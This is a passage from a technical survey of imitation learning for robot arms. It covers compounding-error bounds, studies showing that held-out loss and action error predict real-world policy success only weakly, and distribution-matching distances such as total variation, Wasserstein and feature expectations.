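One way to prove the bound is to imagine running the policy and a deterministic demonstrator side by side with the same random events, so that the cup starts in the same place and slips in the same way for both. Until they first choose different actions, they are in the same state and incur the same costs. The probability that they ever choose different actions is at most the sum of the probabilities of a mismatch at each step, which is Tε. After they first differ, the policy's cost can exceed the demonstrator's by at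 most 1 at each remaining step, and there are at most *T* of those steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

### A hundred steps with a 1% error

Suppose the arm has to carry a full cup along a counter in 100 steps, and each step gets a penalty of 1 if the cup isn't upright in the hand and 0 if it is. The demonstrator never tilts or drops the cup. Two policies each have a 1% chance of a wrong action at every step where the cup is still upright.

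When one policy makes a mistake, it tilts the cup for a single step and straightens it with its next action. It makes one mistake per trial on average, so its expected cost is 1. When the other policy makes a mistake, it drops the cup and can't recover. Its chance of completing all 100 steps without dropping the cup is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that it has dropped the cup by step *t* is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over the 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 37.

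Both policies have an expected held-out error of 1%. The held-out demonstrations contain no tilted or dropped cups, so they can't show what either policy would do after tilting or dropping one. A policy with a 2% error that recovered at once would incur a loss of about 2, so the policy with the lowest held-out error could be many times worse than one with a higher error.

The bound doesn't help here. It gives 100² × 0.01 = 100, and no policy could cost more than 100 anyway. It becomes informative only at much lower error rates:

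| Error per step | Cost if the policy recovers at once | Cost if it never recovers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the engineer would need an error rate of 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy is that accurate would take about 30,000 independent test moments without a mismatch. Moments in real recordings are not independent, so it would take more. Longer tasks also require a lower error rate, since doubling the task length *T* quadruples T²ε.

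The bound is well above 37, the cost of the policy that drops the cup, because ε is an average over the trial and the mistakes could all come at the start. A policy that always dropped the cup at step 1, but matched the demonstrator in every later recorded moment, would also have a held-out error of 1%. It would cost the full 100, so no smaller bound could cover this case. Ross and colleagues note more generally that the bound is tight, citing a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction becomes the input for the next. With an error rate of 1% when its inputs are correct, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over a sequence of 100, compared with one if mistakes didn't spread.

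### When somebody could recover

Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for tasks where one wrong action does limited damage. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any single wrong action and finish the trial at an extra cost of at most *u*. If ε is now the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, the policy's total extra cost is at most *uTε*.

In the proof, the policy acts for some number of steps and then the demonstrator takes over. Handing over after step 10 instead of step 9 changes only who acts at step 10. This adds nothing to the total cost if both would choose the same action, and at most *u* otherwise. Moving the handover from the start of the trial to the end, one step at a time, therefore adds at most uTε. If the demonstrator could always straighten a tilted cup by the next step, *u* would be 1, and a policy with a 1% error would have an extra cost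 of at most 1 over 100 steps. If any wrong action could drop the cup, *u* could be as high as 100, and the bound would be no better than before.

This ε can't be estimated from held-out demonstrations, because they record the states the demonstrator reached, not the ones the policy reaches. To measure it, someone has to run the policy and ask what the demonstrator would have done in each state it reached. DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the policy. In their tests, a human expert supplied the actions for a racing game, and a planning program supplied them for Super Mario Bros. Getting the corrections is harder for a robot arm, because few people could watch a recording and say what command each of six joints should have received.

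### Longer horizons and log loss

The same quadratic growth appears when trials have no fixed end and the return includes a discount factor γ. In that case 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of *T* and is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, assume finitely many states and actions and rewards between −R and R, and prove that:

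lost return ≤ 2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the demonstrator's. It equals the policy's expected log loss minus the demonstrator's own expected log loss. When actions are discrete, the demonstrator's loss is never negative, so an engineer who doesn't know it can use the policy's expected log loss as an upper bound on ε.

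With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 2,800, although no two returns could differ by more than 200. A bound of 20 would require an ε of about 0.0000005. Xu and colleagues show that quadratic growth in the effective horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example has a starting state and two other states, neither of which the policy can leave after entering it, so one wrong action at the start affects every later reward. Methods that match the demonstrator's states as well as the actions can have bounds that grow only in proportion to the effective horizon.

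They also bound the lost return in terms of the number of recorded state–action pairs, *m*, without a held-out test. If the demonstrator and the learned policy are both deterministic, and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the demonstrator's, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. With a million candidate policies, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, roughly 17,000 pairs would bring it down to 20. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, though, and they may not include the demonstrator's.

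Longer tasks aren't always harder to imitate. Simchowitz and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, who found that a learner that minimises log loss may do no worse as the horizon grows. This requires that the range of total rewards doesn't grow with the length of the trial, as when a trial either succeeds or fails, and that the learner can keep its error over the whole trial small.

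Log loss suits this kind of analysis because it adds up over a trial. The total log loss on one demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose all of the demonstrator's actions. Suppose the actions are discrete and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and always succeeds. If the policy's expected total log loss per demonstration is *L*, its success rate is at least e⁻ᴸ. For example, a policy that gives each of the demonstrator's 100 actions a probability of 0.99 has a total log loss of about 1, which guarantees a success rate of at least about 37%. A total of 0.1 would guarantee about 90%.

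The number of steps doesn't appear in this guarantee, but the loss is summed over every step, so the total stays low in a longer demonstration only if the loss per step falls. That can happen when a task repeats the same few movements, because a longer demonstration then contains more examples of each. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the T²ε bound, which holds the error per step fixed as the trial gets longer.

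### Continuous actions

Most of these guarantees depend on the policy choosing exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. The joint angles of a robot arm are continuous, so a policy can realistically only come close to that action. Each small difference puts the arm in a slightly different state, and the outcome depends on whether the difference shrinks or grows over the following steps.

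A simplified version of an example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows how a policy can have a perfect held-out loss and still fail. Suppose a cup can slide away from the centre of the robot's palm, and its offset at step *t* is xₜ. Without any correction, the offset grows by 5% per step. Depending on how the hand is built, it either stays on the same side or switches sides each time. The policy corrects by *k* times the offset, so:

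xₜ₊₁ = (1.05 + k) xₜ if the offset stays on the same side

xₜ₊₁ = (−1.05 + k) xₜ if it switches sides

The two multipliers are 2.1 apart, so whatever *k* is, at least one of them has a size of at least 1.05. The demonstrator knows the hand and keeps the cup exactly centred, so the demonstrations contain no corrections and don't show which formula applies. A policy trained on them could easily have the wrong *k*, and an offset of 1 mm would then grow to at least 13 cm within 100 steps. *k* doesn't affect the held-out loss, because the offset is zero at every recorded moment.

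The cup in this example slides away unless somebody corrects it, so it may not be surprising that small errors grow. The main theorem in Simchowitz and colleagues is stronger because it covers systems where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system receives no commands and when the demonstrator is in control. They construct a family of such tasks in which a learner can achieve a small action error on the demonstrator's states. But if the learned policy is smooth, has no memory and adds the same randomness (if any) in every state, its extra cost in at least one of the tasks exceeds that action error by a factor that grows like 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and over two million at 300. The result applies to every learning method whose only data are the demonstrations, even if it is given the cost function.

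This is a worst case, and most robot tasks are probably easier, but it means that a small action error guarantees little without further assumptions about the task or the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also ran an experiment on a system built for their proof. Over a single training run of behaviour cloning, the held-out loss fell while the policy performed worse when run. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tested, because the system settles by itself if it isn't disturbed much. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), which the theorem does not cover, avoided the exponential growth. If the system is unstable when left alone, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no type of policy is safe in the worst case, and the error can double at every step.

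There are two ways to get a useful guarantee from action error. One is to show that disturbances die away when the learned policy is in control. The extra cost is then at most a fixed multiple of the action error, however long the trial. But the engineer can't show this from demonstrations alone, and would have to know a good deal about how the arm and the cup respond. The other way is to collect more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the multiplier on the action error grows only in proportion to the length of the trial if the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out, the demonstrator corrects disturbances, both policies are smooth and the action error is small enough. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can provide that spread. In the palm example, a few recordings of an off-centre cup would show which way to correct it, and a policy with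 the wrong *k* would then have a higher held-out loss.

### Only as good as the demonstrator

All of these guarantees compare the policy with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator spills coffee in 30% of trials, a perfect copy will too. Its classification error and squared action error could both be zero, and the T²ε bound would correctly imply that it performs no worse than the demonstrator. To infer the policy's absolute performance from these guarantees, someone has to judge the demonstrations, for example by counting the spills.

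A comparison with a good demonstrator can still be valuable. Suppose a policy has at most a 10% chance of ever departing from the demonstrator who always lifts the cup cleanly. It can then lose at most 0.1 under Reward 1, which ranges from 0 to 1, and at most 0.2 under Reward 2, which ranges from −1 to 1. An engineer who can't tell which reward is right can rely on the larger figure, but only if there is a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be. If the worst outcome is a scalded child, a 10% chance of departing from the demonstrator is not reassuring, even if the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

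A high held-out loss doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Suppose the demonstrator always lifts the cup by the handle, and the policy always grips it around the body. The policy could differ from the demonstrator at nearly every moment and still lift the cup cleanly each time. It could even do better than a demonstrator whose hands shake, but the steadier movements would still raise its held-out loss.

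## How well held-out loss has predicted performance in experiments

Because the guarantees for held-out loss are often too loose to be useful, researchers have tested whether policies with a lower loss perform better. They train several policies, calculate each one's loss on held-out demonstrations, and compare it with how well the policy performs in trials. Loss has usually predicted performance only weakly, and in two recent experiments the policy with the lowest loss or error almost never succeeded.

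Several of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same policies and lies between −1 and +1. A correlation of −1 means that policies with lower errors always succeeded more often. A correlation of 0 means the two orderings are unrelated, and a positive one means that policies with lower errors tended to do worse.

### Driving, Minecraft and simulated arms

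Some of the earlier evidence comes from driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They compared each model's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. In an unfamiliar town, the Pearson correlation between the two, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was only 0.39 in absolute value. They also made 12 comparisons of the kind a developer makes, such as between amounts of training data or between losses to minimise. Picking the model with the lowest squared error gave the model that drove best in six of them, while picking at random would have done so in four or five.

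Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, trained a network on recordings of people playing the game. The player must complete 11 subtasks, ending with an iron pickaxe, and each earns a predefined reward, so the researchers could calculate the policy's average return. During training, the log loss on unseen human play rose, which normally indicates that a network is memorising its training data, but the return kept improving. Three training runs also had nearly identical losses, but the performance of the networks saved during those runs rose and fell without following the loss.

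In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested the saved checkpoints of their robot-arm policies in simulation, with 50 trials for each. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower than that of the best checkpoint from the same run. The best of dozens of checkpoints scores highest partly by luck, which probably exaggerates the smaller gaps, but luck can't explain the gaps at or near 100%.

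According to Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024), practitioners had no clear consensus on how to use held-out data to choose a checkpoint.

### Four types of policy on one arm

Cowling studied this question with four types of policy, using his ball-and-basket task with two other balls as distractions. ACT outputs the next 100 actions directly and learns by minimising their error. Diffusion Policy turns random numbers into actions by removing noise in steps. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which are large networks trained on images, text and robot recordings before being adapted to a particular task. Both produce actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Cowling trained each type on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 for testing.

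The four types minimise different losses, so he compared them by action error. He defined it as the average distance between the joint positions that the policy outputs and the ones the demonstrator commanded:

action error = (1 / NHJ) Σ |â − a|, summed over N recorded moments, H future steps and J = 6 joints

Here â is the policy's action and *a* is the demonstrator's. *H* is the number of steps the robot would carry out before the policy plans again.

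Cowling tested 82 checkpoints in 930 trials, using ten standard arrangements of the balls. Every type of policy did better with more demonstrations. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 trial out of 40 with 12 demonstrations and in 37 out of 40 with 100. Action error also fell with more demonstrations, so policies with lower errors tended to succeed more often.

However, an engineer already knows how many demonstrations a policy was trained on, so action error is only useful if it provides information beyond that number. To test this, Cowling simulated the correlation that would arise if a policy's chance of success depended only on its type and its number of demonstrations. He also measured the correlation among policies trained on the same demonstrations. Diffusion Policy appears twice in his results because he trained it both on the full recordings and on recordings without the wait before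 the demonstrator first moves.

| Policy type | Correlation of action error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations | Correlation among policies with the same demonstrations | Trials in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
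| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Action error predicted success about as well as the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations between action error and success was distinguishable from chance. A relation could still exist, because most checkpoints had only ten trials, which made the success rates rough estimates. But it would have to be weak to go undetected in all five rows.

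Comparing different types of policy by action error gave worse results. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between action error and success across the five rows was +0.90, so ranking them from lowest to highest error almost exactly reversed their ranking by success. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 trials.

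The +0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only five entries, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in 24. The comparison also favours policies that plan over short periods, because errors grow with distance into the future. Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy over only 24. These results don't show that low error generally predicts failure, but an engineer who had chosen the type with the lowest error would have ended up with a nearly useless policy.

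### The arm that never starts

The most common failure in the study was an arm that never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator moved in every one. A policy prone to it may even score better on them. A full recording begins with a short wait, during which the correct action is to hold still. A policy that always holds still at rest gets the wait right and gets only a few moments wrong when the demonstrator starts to move. After that, each recorded image shows an arm already in motion, and the policy may predict the rest of the movement well. On the real arm, no demonstrator starts the movement. The policy holds the arm still, the next image looks the same, and the policy holds still again.

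The results of trimming the recordings support this explanation. In paired comparisons, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 2 of 40 trials when Cowling trained it on full recordings and in 34 of 70 when he trained it on trimmed ones. Its action error was slightly higher after trimming, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because he trimmed the held-out demonstrations too.

For SmolVLA, action error predicted success after the arm started moving better than it predicted whether the arm would start. Its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18, but its correlation with success among the trials that did start was −0.81. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only two types that Cowling scored over the same number of steps. At 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. SmolVLA started in only 21 of 40 trials.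 Among the trials that started, its success rate was 71%, against 73% for π0.5.

The −0.81 comes from policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, so it may again partly reflect the amount of data. The differences in starting are harder to explain that way. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their action errors differed by about 1%.

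One person carried out this study in one laboratory, using one arm and one task. Failure to start might be rare on other robots, or in recordings where the demonstrator moves immediately. But Cowling notes that driving researchers have described the same problem in cars that stop and then fail to move off, after training on data in which a stationary car usually stays stationary.

### A thousand trials per model

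Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, avoided small samples by working mostly in simulation, where they could run 1,000 trials for each model. A simulated version of the same kind of arm had to move a chess king between two named squares, such as e4 and a5. They adapted π0.5 with five sets of demonstrations, ranging in size from 100 to 10,000, and held out 30 more demonstrations.

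With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, and it had more than doubled by the end of training. Over the same period, the success rate rose from zero to 10%. No model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, whatever the number of demonstrations. A developer who followed the usual rule of keeping the model with the lowest held-out loss would have chosen one that never succeeded.

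Action error fell steadily during training but didn't distinguish good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, the models trained on the five sets had action errors between 22 and 24 mm, while their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. With 1,000 trials per model, the uncertainty in each success rate is about three percentage points, which is too small to explain that range.

Kripner and Straka measured the losses and action errors on models that were still training at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), but they measured these success rates after a short extra stage in which the learning rate fell to zero. In one case, that stage raised success from 29% to 60%. Some of the disagreement could therefore arise because the errors and the success rates belong to slightly different models. This doesn't justify choosing the model with the lowest loss,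 however, since models that stopped so early failed even after the extra stage. The study also covers only one task, with a single training run for each setting.

### Other reasons for the mismatch

Because of compounding error, policies end up in situations that the demonstrator never reached. Codevilla and colleagues showed that held-out error predicts success better when the held-out data includes such situations. When they measured the steering error on drives with deliberately disturbed steering, its correlation with success rose from 0.39 to 0.54. When they used images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, it rose to 0.77. Those images resemble the view from a car that has begun to turn off course, so they test whether the policy would correct itself. An engineer with a robot arm could record similar data by nudging the arm during the held-out demonstrations.

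Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Cowling ran his main trials in dimmer light than he had used for the recordings. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings started in 2 of 50 trials in dim light and in 16 of 50 with the same checkpoints in brighter light. Held-out demonstrations from the recording sessions all have the original lighting, so dimming the room later would not change the loss on them.

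Averaging can hide brief but serious mistakes. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving models with similar average errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. In a plot of its steering, the most obvious difference was a single large error during a turn. The chess task probably has the same problem. On the real arm, a grasp a few millimetres off the king's axis topples the piece, and the king toppled in about a third of all simulated trials. An average action error of 22 mm over whole demonstrations is a poor measure of the gripper's accuracy when it closes.

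A policy can also get a high error for acting sensibly. In the earlier example, where demonstrators pass a bottle on either side equally often, a policy that drives the arm into the bottle has a lower squared error than one that picks a side at random. If left is −1 and right is +1, the first policy outputs 0 and has a squared error of 1, while the second is off by 2 half the time and has an average squared error of 2. With absolute error, which Cowling used, both policies have an average error of 1.

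Amiranashvili and colleagues blame this kind of variety for the rising loss in Minecraft, where people play in too many different ways for one player's actions to reliably predict another's. A network tends to become more confident as it trains, so its log loss is high whenever a new player does something different, even if the network's choice was just as good. They also found that the policy performed much better when it sampled actions from the network's probabilities than when it always took the most probable action. Log loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in both cases.

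Diffusion and flow-matching policies have a further problem, because their loss doesn't measure the error of the actions they finally output. Diffusion Policy trains a network to predict the random noise added to a demonstrated action. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many noise levels. In a trial, the policy starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly to produce an action.

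Suppose the demonstrator moved a joint to 42 degrees in a held-out demonstration, and the most similar training demonstration had 40. The computer adds 0.1 degrees of noise, which makes the angle 42.1. A network that has memorised its training data will restore this to 40, so it predicts 2.1 degrees of noise. That is 21 times the true amount and gives a very high loss. But the action the policy outputs is only 2 degrees off, which may be close enough to pick up the ball.

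Cowling found this pattern in all his diffusion and SmolVLA runs. The held-out loss was lowest at the first of the ten saved checkpoints, then rose to two to five times its initial value. The action error stayed roughly level in runs with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% in runs with 200. Stopping training at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through and missed any later fall in action error. The same mechanism may explain the rising loss in the chess experiment, since π0.5 uses flow matching. ACT doesn't have this problem because its loss is itself an action error.

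### Scoring only the critical moments

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tried to fix the averaging problem by ignoring the parts of a demonstration where precision hardly matters. When an arm moves a bottle, for example, it has to grasp the neck accurately, but it can take a high or a low path to the destination. The journey takes up most of the recording and varies a lot between demonstrations, so it dominates the average error. Their method calculates the error as follows:

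1. A vision-language model examines the video of each held-out demonstration and marks the critical intervals. It follows the same written instructions for every task, which tell it to look for purposeful contact with an object, precise positioning near a target, and movements that look difficult or risky.
2. The policy predicts actions for the moments in those intervals. Each prediction covers many steps, so successive predictions overlap, and the computer averages the overlapping ones. Robots often do the same in real trials to make their movements smoother.
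3. The computer compares the predicted actions with the demonstrator's and allows for small differences in timing, so that a policy isn't penalised for closing the gripper a fraction of a second late.
4. The final score is the median of these errors over all the critical moments.

The error at a single moment in step 3 is:

error = minimum over P of (1/|P|) Σ ‖âₚ − a_q‖², summed over the pairs (p, q) in P, with |p − q| ≤ w

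*P* is a way of pairing the predicted steps with the demonstrated ones without changing their order, and |P| is the number of pairs. The limit *w* is the largest difference in timing that the method allows, which was one step in simulation.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 27 simulated checkpoints that differed in design, amount of data and length of training. The rank correlation with success was −0.87 for critical-interval error and −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The difference was larger for picking a single policy. The policy with the lowest critical-interval error was the best of the 27, while the one with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best. Among five policies that differed only in their amount of training data, ordinary error again ranked them in nearly reverse order, with a correlation of +0.90, compared with −0.70 for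 critical-interval error.

Most of the improvement came from measuring error only during the critical intervals. Doing this with ordinary error, without the averaging or the allowance for timing, brought the correlation to −0.78. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so they don't have to be exact. The −0.87 correlation may be slightly overstated, because the settings for averaging and timing were the ones that worked best on these same 27 checkpoints.

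The method is less dependable when conditions differ from those in training. Huang and colleagues tested three kinds of change, each time using held-out demonstrations recorded under the new conditions. When they placed objects outside the training area, the correlation stayed strong at −0.88. When they changed the background and the table's texture, it was −0.66, no better than the −0.68 for ordinary error. With five tasks absent from training, it was −0.69, far better than the −0.36 for ordinary error, but the policy with the lowest critical-interval error still succeeded 12 percentage points less often than the best one. Many of the policies almost never succeeded with the new tasks or the new textures, which would make them hard to rank by any measure.

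The results on a real arm were mixed. For pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, critical-interval error ranked the policies perfectly and ordinary error didn't. However, each real-world comparison involved only four policies, and a random ranking of four has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. The correlations were less consistent for folding a towel and pulling out a plug, where different people recorded the training data and the held-out demonstrations. In one case, critical-interval error had a correlation of +0.40. A policy that learned one person's habits can get a high error just because it is compared with another person's demonstrations.

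Critical intervals don't solve every problem with held-out error. A policy that grasps the bottle in a way no demonstrator used would still get a high error. The method also wouldn't detect an arm that never starts. Leaving out the initial wait would stop rewarding the policy for holding still, but the error would then be measured only at moments when the arm had already moved in the demonstrations.

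Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tried to emphasise the important moments in a different way, by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and calculated how much its predictions varied. They tested 82 models on longer and more complicated simulated routes than Codevilla and colleagues had used, and compared the errors with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

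The two error measures that had correlated best with success in the earlier study, at about 0.65 each, correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The uncertainty-weighted error reached 0.69, 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure they tried. This modest gain didn't carry over to every test. When they drove a small remote-controlled car along longer outdoor routes, ordinary action error predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted error did.

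### What held-out loss is still good for

Cowling recommends held-out loss for finding broken runs, such as those with a faulty training recipe or the wrong list of demonstrations, because their errors stand out from those of other runs. Held-out loss can identify these runs even if it doesn't rank working policies correctly.

Held-out error can also show whether a policy is still learning to predict the demonstrator. ACT came within 2% of its final action error after 20% to 40% of its planned training, which suggests that the remaining training helped little. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might be worthwhile. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the engineer has to use action error because the held-out loss rises from the start.

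But there is little evidence that success levels off when action error does. Cowling ran only finished policies on the arm, so he couldn't check this. He cites the Hugging Face experiment, in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its held-out loss changed by only 2%. An engineer who stopped training when the loss leveled off would have missed that improvement.

Held-out loss sometimes ranks closely related policies correctly. When Huang and colleagues varied only the length of training, ordinary squared error ranked all five checkpoints correctly. But when they varied the amount of data, the same measure ranked the policies in almost the reverse of the correct order, which would have been hard to predict. If an engineer has already run a few policies of the same kind on the robot, it makes sense to check whether the error ranks those correctly before relying on it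 for others. Without this check, even using the error to make a shortlist is risky, because it might exclude the best policy. Cowling advises against using held-out measures to choose which policies to test on the robot, or to choose between types of policy or finished checkpoints.

Cowling also suggests a test that uses held-out demonstrations without computing an average error. He would show each policy the opening images, recorded while the arm is still at rest, and check whether the actions it predicts would move the arm within the first second. This would be an easy way to test for the most common failure in his study, the arm not starting, but he has not yet compared the test's results with how often the real arm starts.

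## Comparing the states a policy reaches with the demonstrator's

An engineer can see where a policy goes after its own first mistake by running it, recording the states it reaches, and measuring how far they are from the demonstrator's. Held-out demonstrations can't show this. The comparison requires trials but no reward function. In a large simulated study from 2021, it was the best of several ways to choose a policy without knowing the reward, but nobody seems to have repeated that study with camera images.

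### Calculating the distance

The engineer runs the policy, say ten times, and logs the state and action at every step. Pooling the moments from all ten trials gives an estimate of p_π(*s*, *a*), the share of its time that the policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*. This is the state distribution d_π from earlier, without the discount and divided by the number of steps *T*. The demonstrations give p_E, the demonstrator's shares, in the same way. The simplest distance between the two is the total variation distance:

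TV = ½ Σ |p_π(s, a) − p_E(s, a)|, summed over all states and actions

It is 0 if the policy and the demonstrator spend the same share of their time on each state-action pair, and 1 if they never take the same action in the same state.

This comparison makes it easy to detect an arm that never starts moving, the most common failure in Cowling's study. If the arm is at rest for the first 5% of each of the demonstrator's recordings and for the whole of the policy's trial, the distance is 0.95.

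The distance also distinguishes the two policies that carried a full cup along a counter with the same held-out error of 1%. The policy that straightens the cup after each mistake has it tilted about 1% of the time, while the policy that drops the cup is without it about 37% of the time. If we compare only states, their distances from the demonstrator are about 0.01 and 0.37.

### A bound on the lost return

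With no discount, the return is *T* times the average reward per step, so the demonstrator's advantage over the policy is:

J(π_E) − J(π) = T × Σ (p_E(s, a) − p_π(s, a)) × r(s, a)

Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if the reward is 1 wherever the demonstrator spends more time than the policy, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance. Whatever the reward function is, therefore:

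|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ T × TV

For a trial of 100 steps and a distance of 0.05, the policy's return is within 5 of the demonstrator's. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the limit doubles to 10. With a discount factor γ and discounted shares, 1/(1 − γ) replaces *T*.

For the two policies with the cup, the bound gives losses of at most 1 and 37, which are also their actual losses. The earlier bound, T²ε, gave 100 for both. The new bound grows only in proportion to *T*, but compounding error still raises it, because when one mistake leads to many bad states, those states appear in the trials and increase the distance.

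### Nearby states and smooth rewards

Total variation treats any two different states as completely different. On a robot arm, the policy will almost never reach exactly the same state as the demonstrator, so the distance between the two raw logs will be 1 even if their states differ only slightly. The engineer could group similar states, but the result would depend on the grouping.

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the states are. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to the work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. The computer matches the policy's moments with the demonstrator's so that the average distance between matched moments is as small as possible:

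W = minimum over Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) × distance(x, y)

Here *x* is one of the policy's recorded moments, *y* is one of the demonstrator's, and Γ(*x*, *y*) is the weight of the match between them. A moment's weight can be split among several matches, but all of it has to be assigned.

If the reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance, the rewards of two matched moments differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. Averaging over all the matches gives:

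|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ T × L × W

If the policy's cup is 1 cm from the demonstrator's on average, and the reward changes by at most 0.01 per centimetre, then the returns differ by at most 1 over 100 steps.

In many tasks, the reward isn't smooth. A cup near the edge of a table is safe until it moves another millimetre and falls. If the reward drops from 1 to 0 within that millimetre, *L* is 10 per centimetre and the bound is 1,000, although no two returns can differ by more than 100.

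### Matching a list of features

An engineer may know what the reward depends on without knowing how much each thing matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, each between 0 and 1:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

In driving, one feature could be whether the car has just hit another car. For the cup, the features might be whether there is coffee on the table and whether the fingers are pressing too hard. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

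Adding up each feature over a trial, with the discount, and averaging over trials gives a list of *k* numbers, μ(π), which Abbeel and Ng call the feature expectations. The return is the weighted sum of these numbers, so:

|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖

The last expression is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Suppose that, ignoring the discount, the policy leaves coffee on the table for three more steps per trial than the demonstrator and presses too hard for four more. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the policy loses at most 5 whatever the weights are.

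The engineer has to list the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the reward also depends on something else, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest effect that this omission has on the reward in any state. The guarantee weakens only a little if the engineer leaves out a slight preference for smooth movement, but it may weaken a lot if they leave out whether a child's hand is next to the cup.

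### A worst case over possible rewards

All of these distances have the same form. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe the search for a good imitator as a game against an opponent who chooses a function *f* from some class *F*, trying to make the policy look as different from the demonstrator as possible:

distance = maximum over f in F of |average of f over the policy's moments − average of f over the demonstrator's|

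If *F* contains every function between 0 and 1, the distance is the total variation distance. If *F* contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is the Wasserstein distance. If *F* contains weighted sums of a fixed list of features, it is a version of the distance in Abbeel and Ng. If the true reward belongs to *F*, the policy's average reward per step can't fall short of the demonstrator's by more than the distance.

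Choosing a distance therefore means choosing which rewards to guard against. A larger class of rewards is less likely to leave out the true one, but it makes the distance larger and harder to estimate. When *F* is too large to search exactly, researchers often train a neural network to find the best *f*. If training doesn't find it, the estimated distance will be too small.

A worst case may be a poor guide to what actually happens. Take Policy A, which spills in 40% of trials, and Policy B, which leaves the cup on the table in 20%. Their rewards depended only on how the trial ended, so it is enough to compare the endings:

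| | Total variation distance | Loss under Reward 1 (limit) | Loss under Reward 2 (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.4 | 0.08 (0.4) | 0.80 (0.8) |
| Policy B | 0.2 | 0.20 (0.2) | 0.20 (0.4) |

B is closer to the demonstrator, so an engineer who used the distance would choose it. That is the wrong choice under Reward 1, where spills hardly matter. But choosing by distance limits the possible loss, because B loses 0.20 under either reward, while A could lose 0.80.

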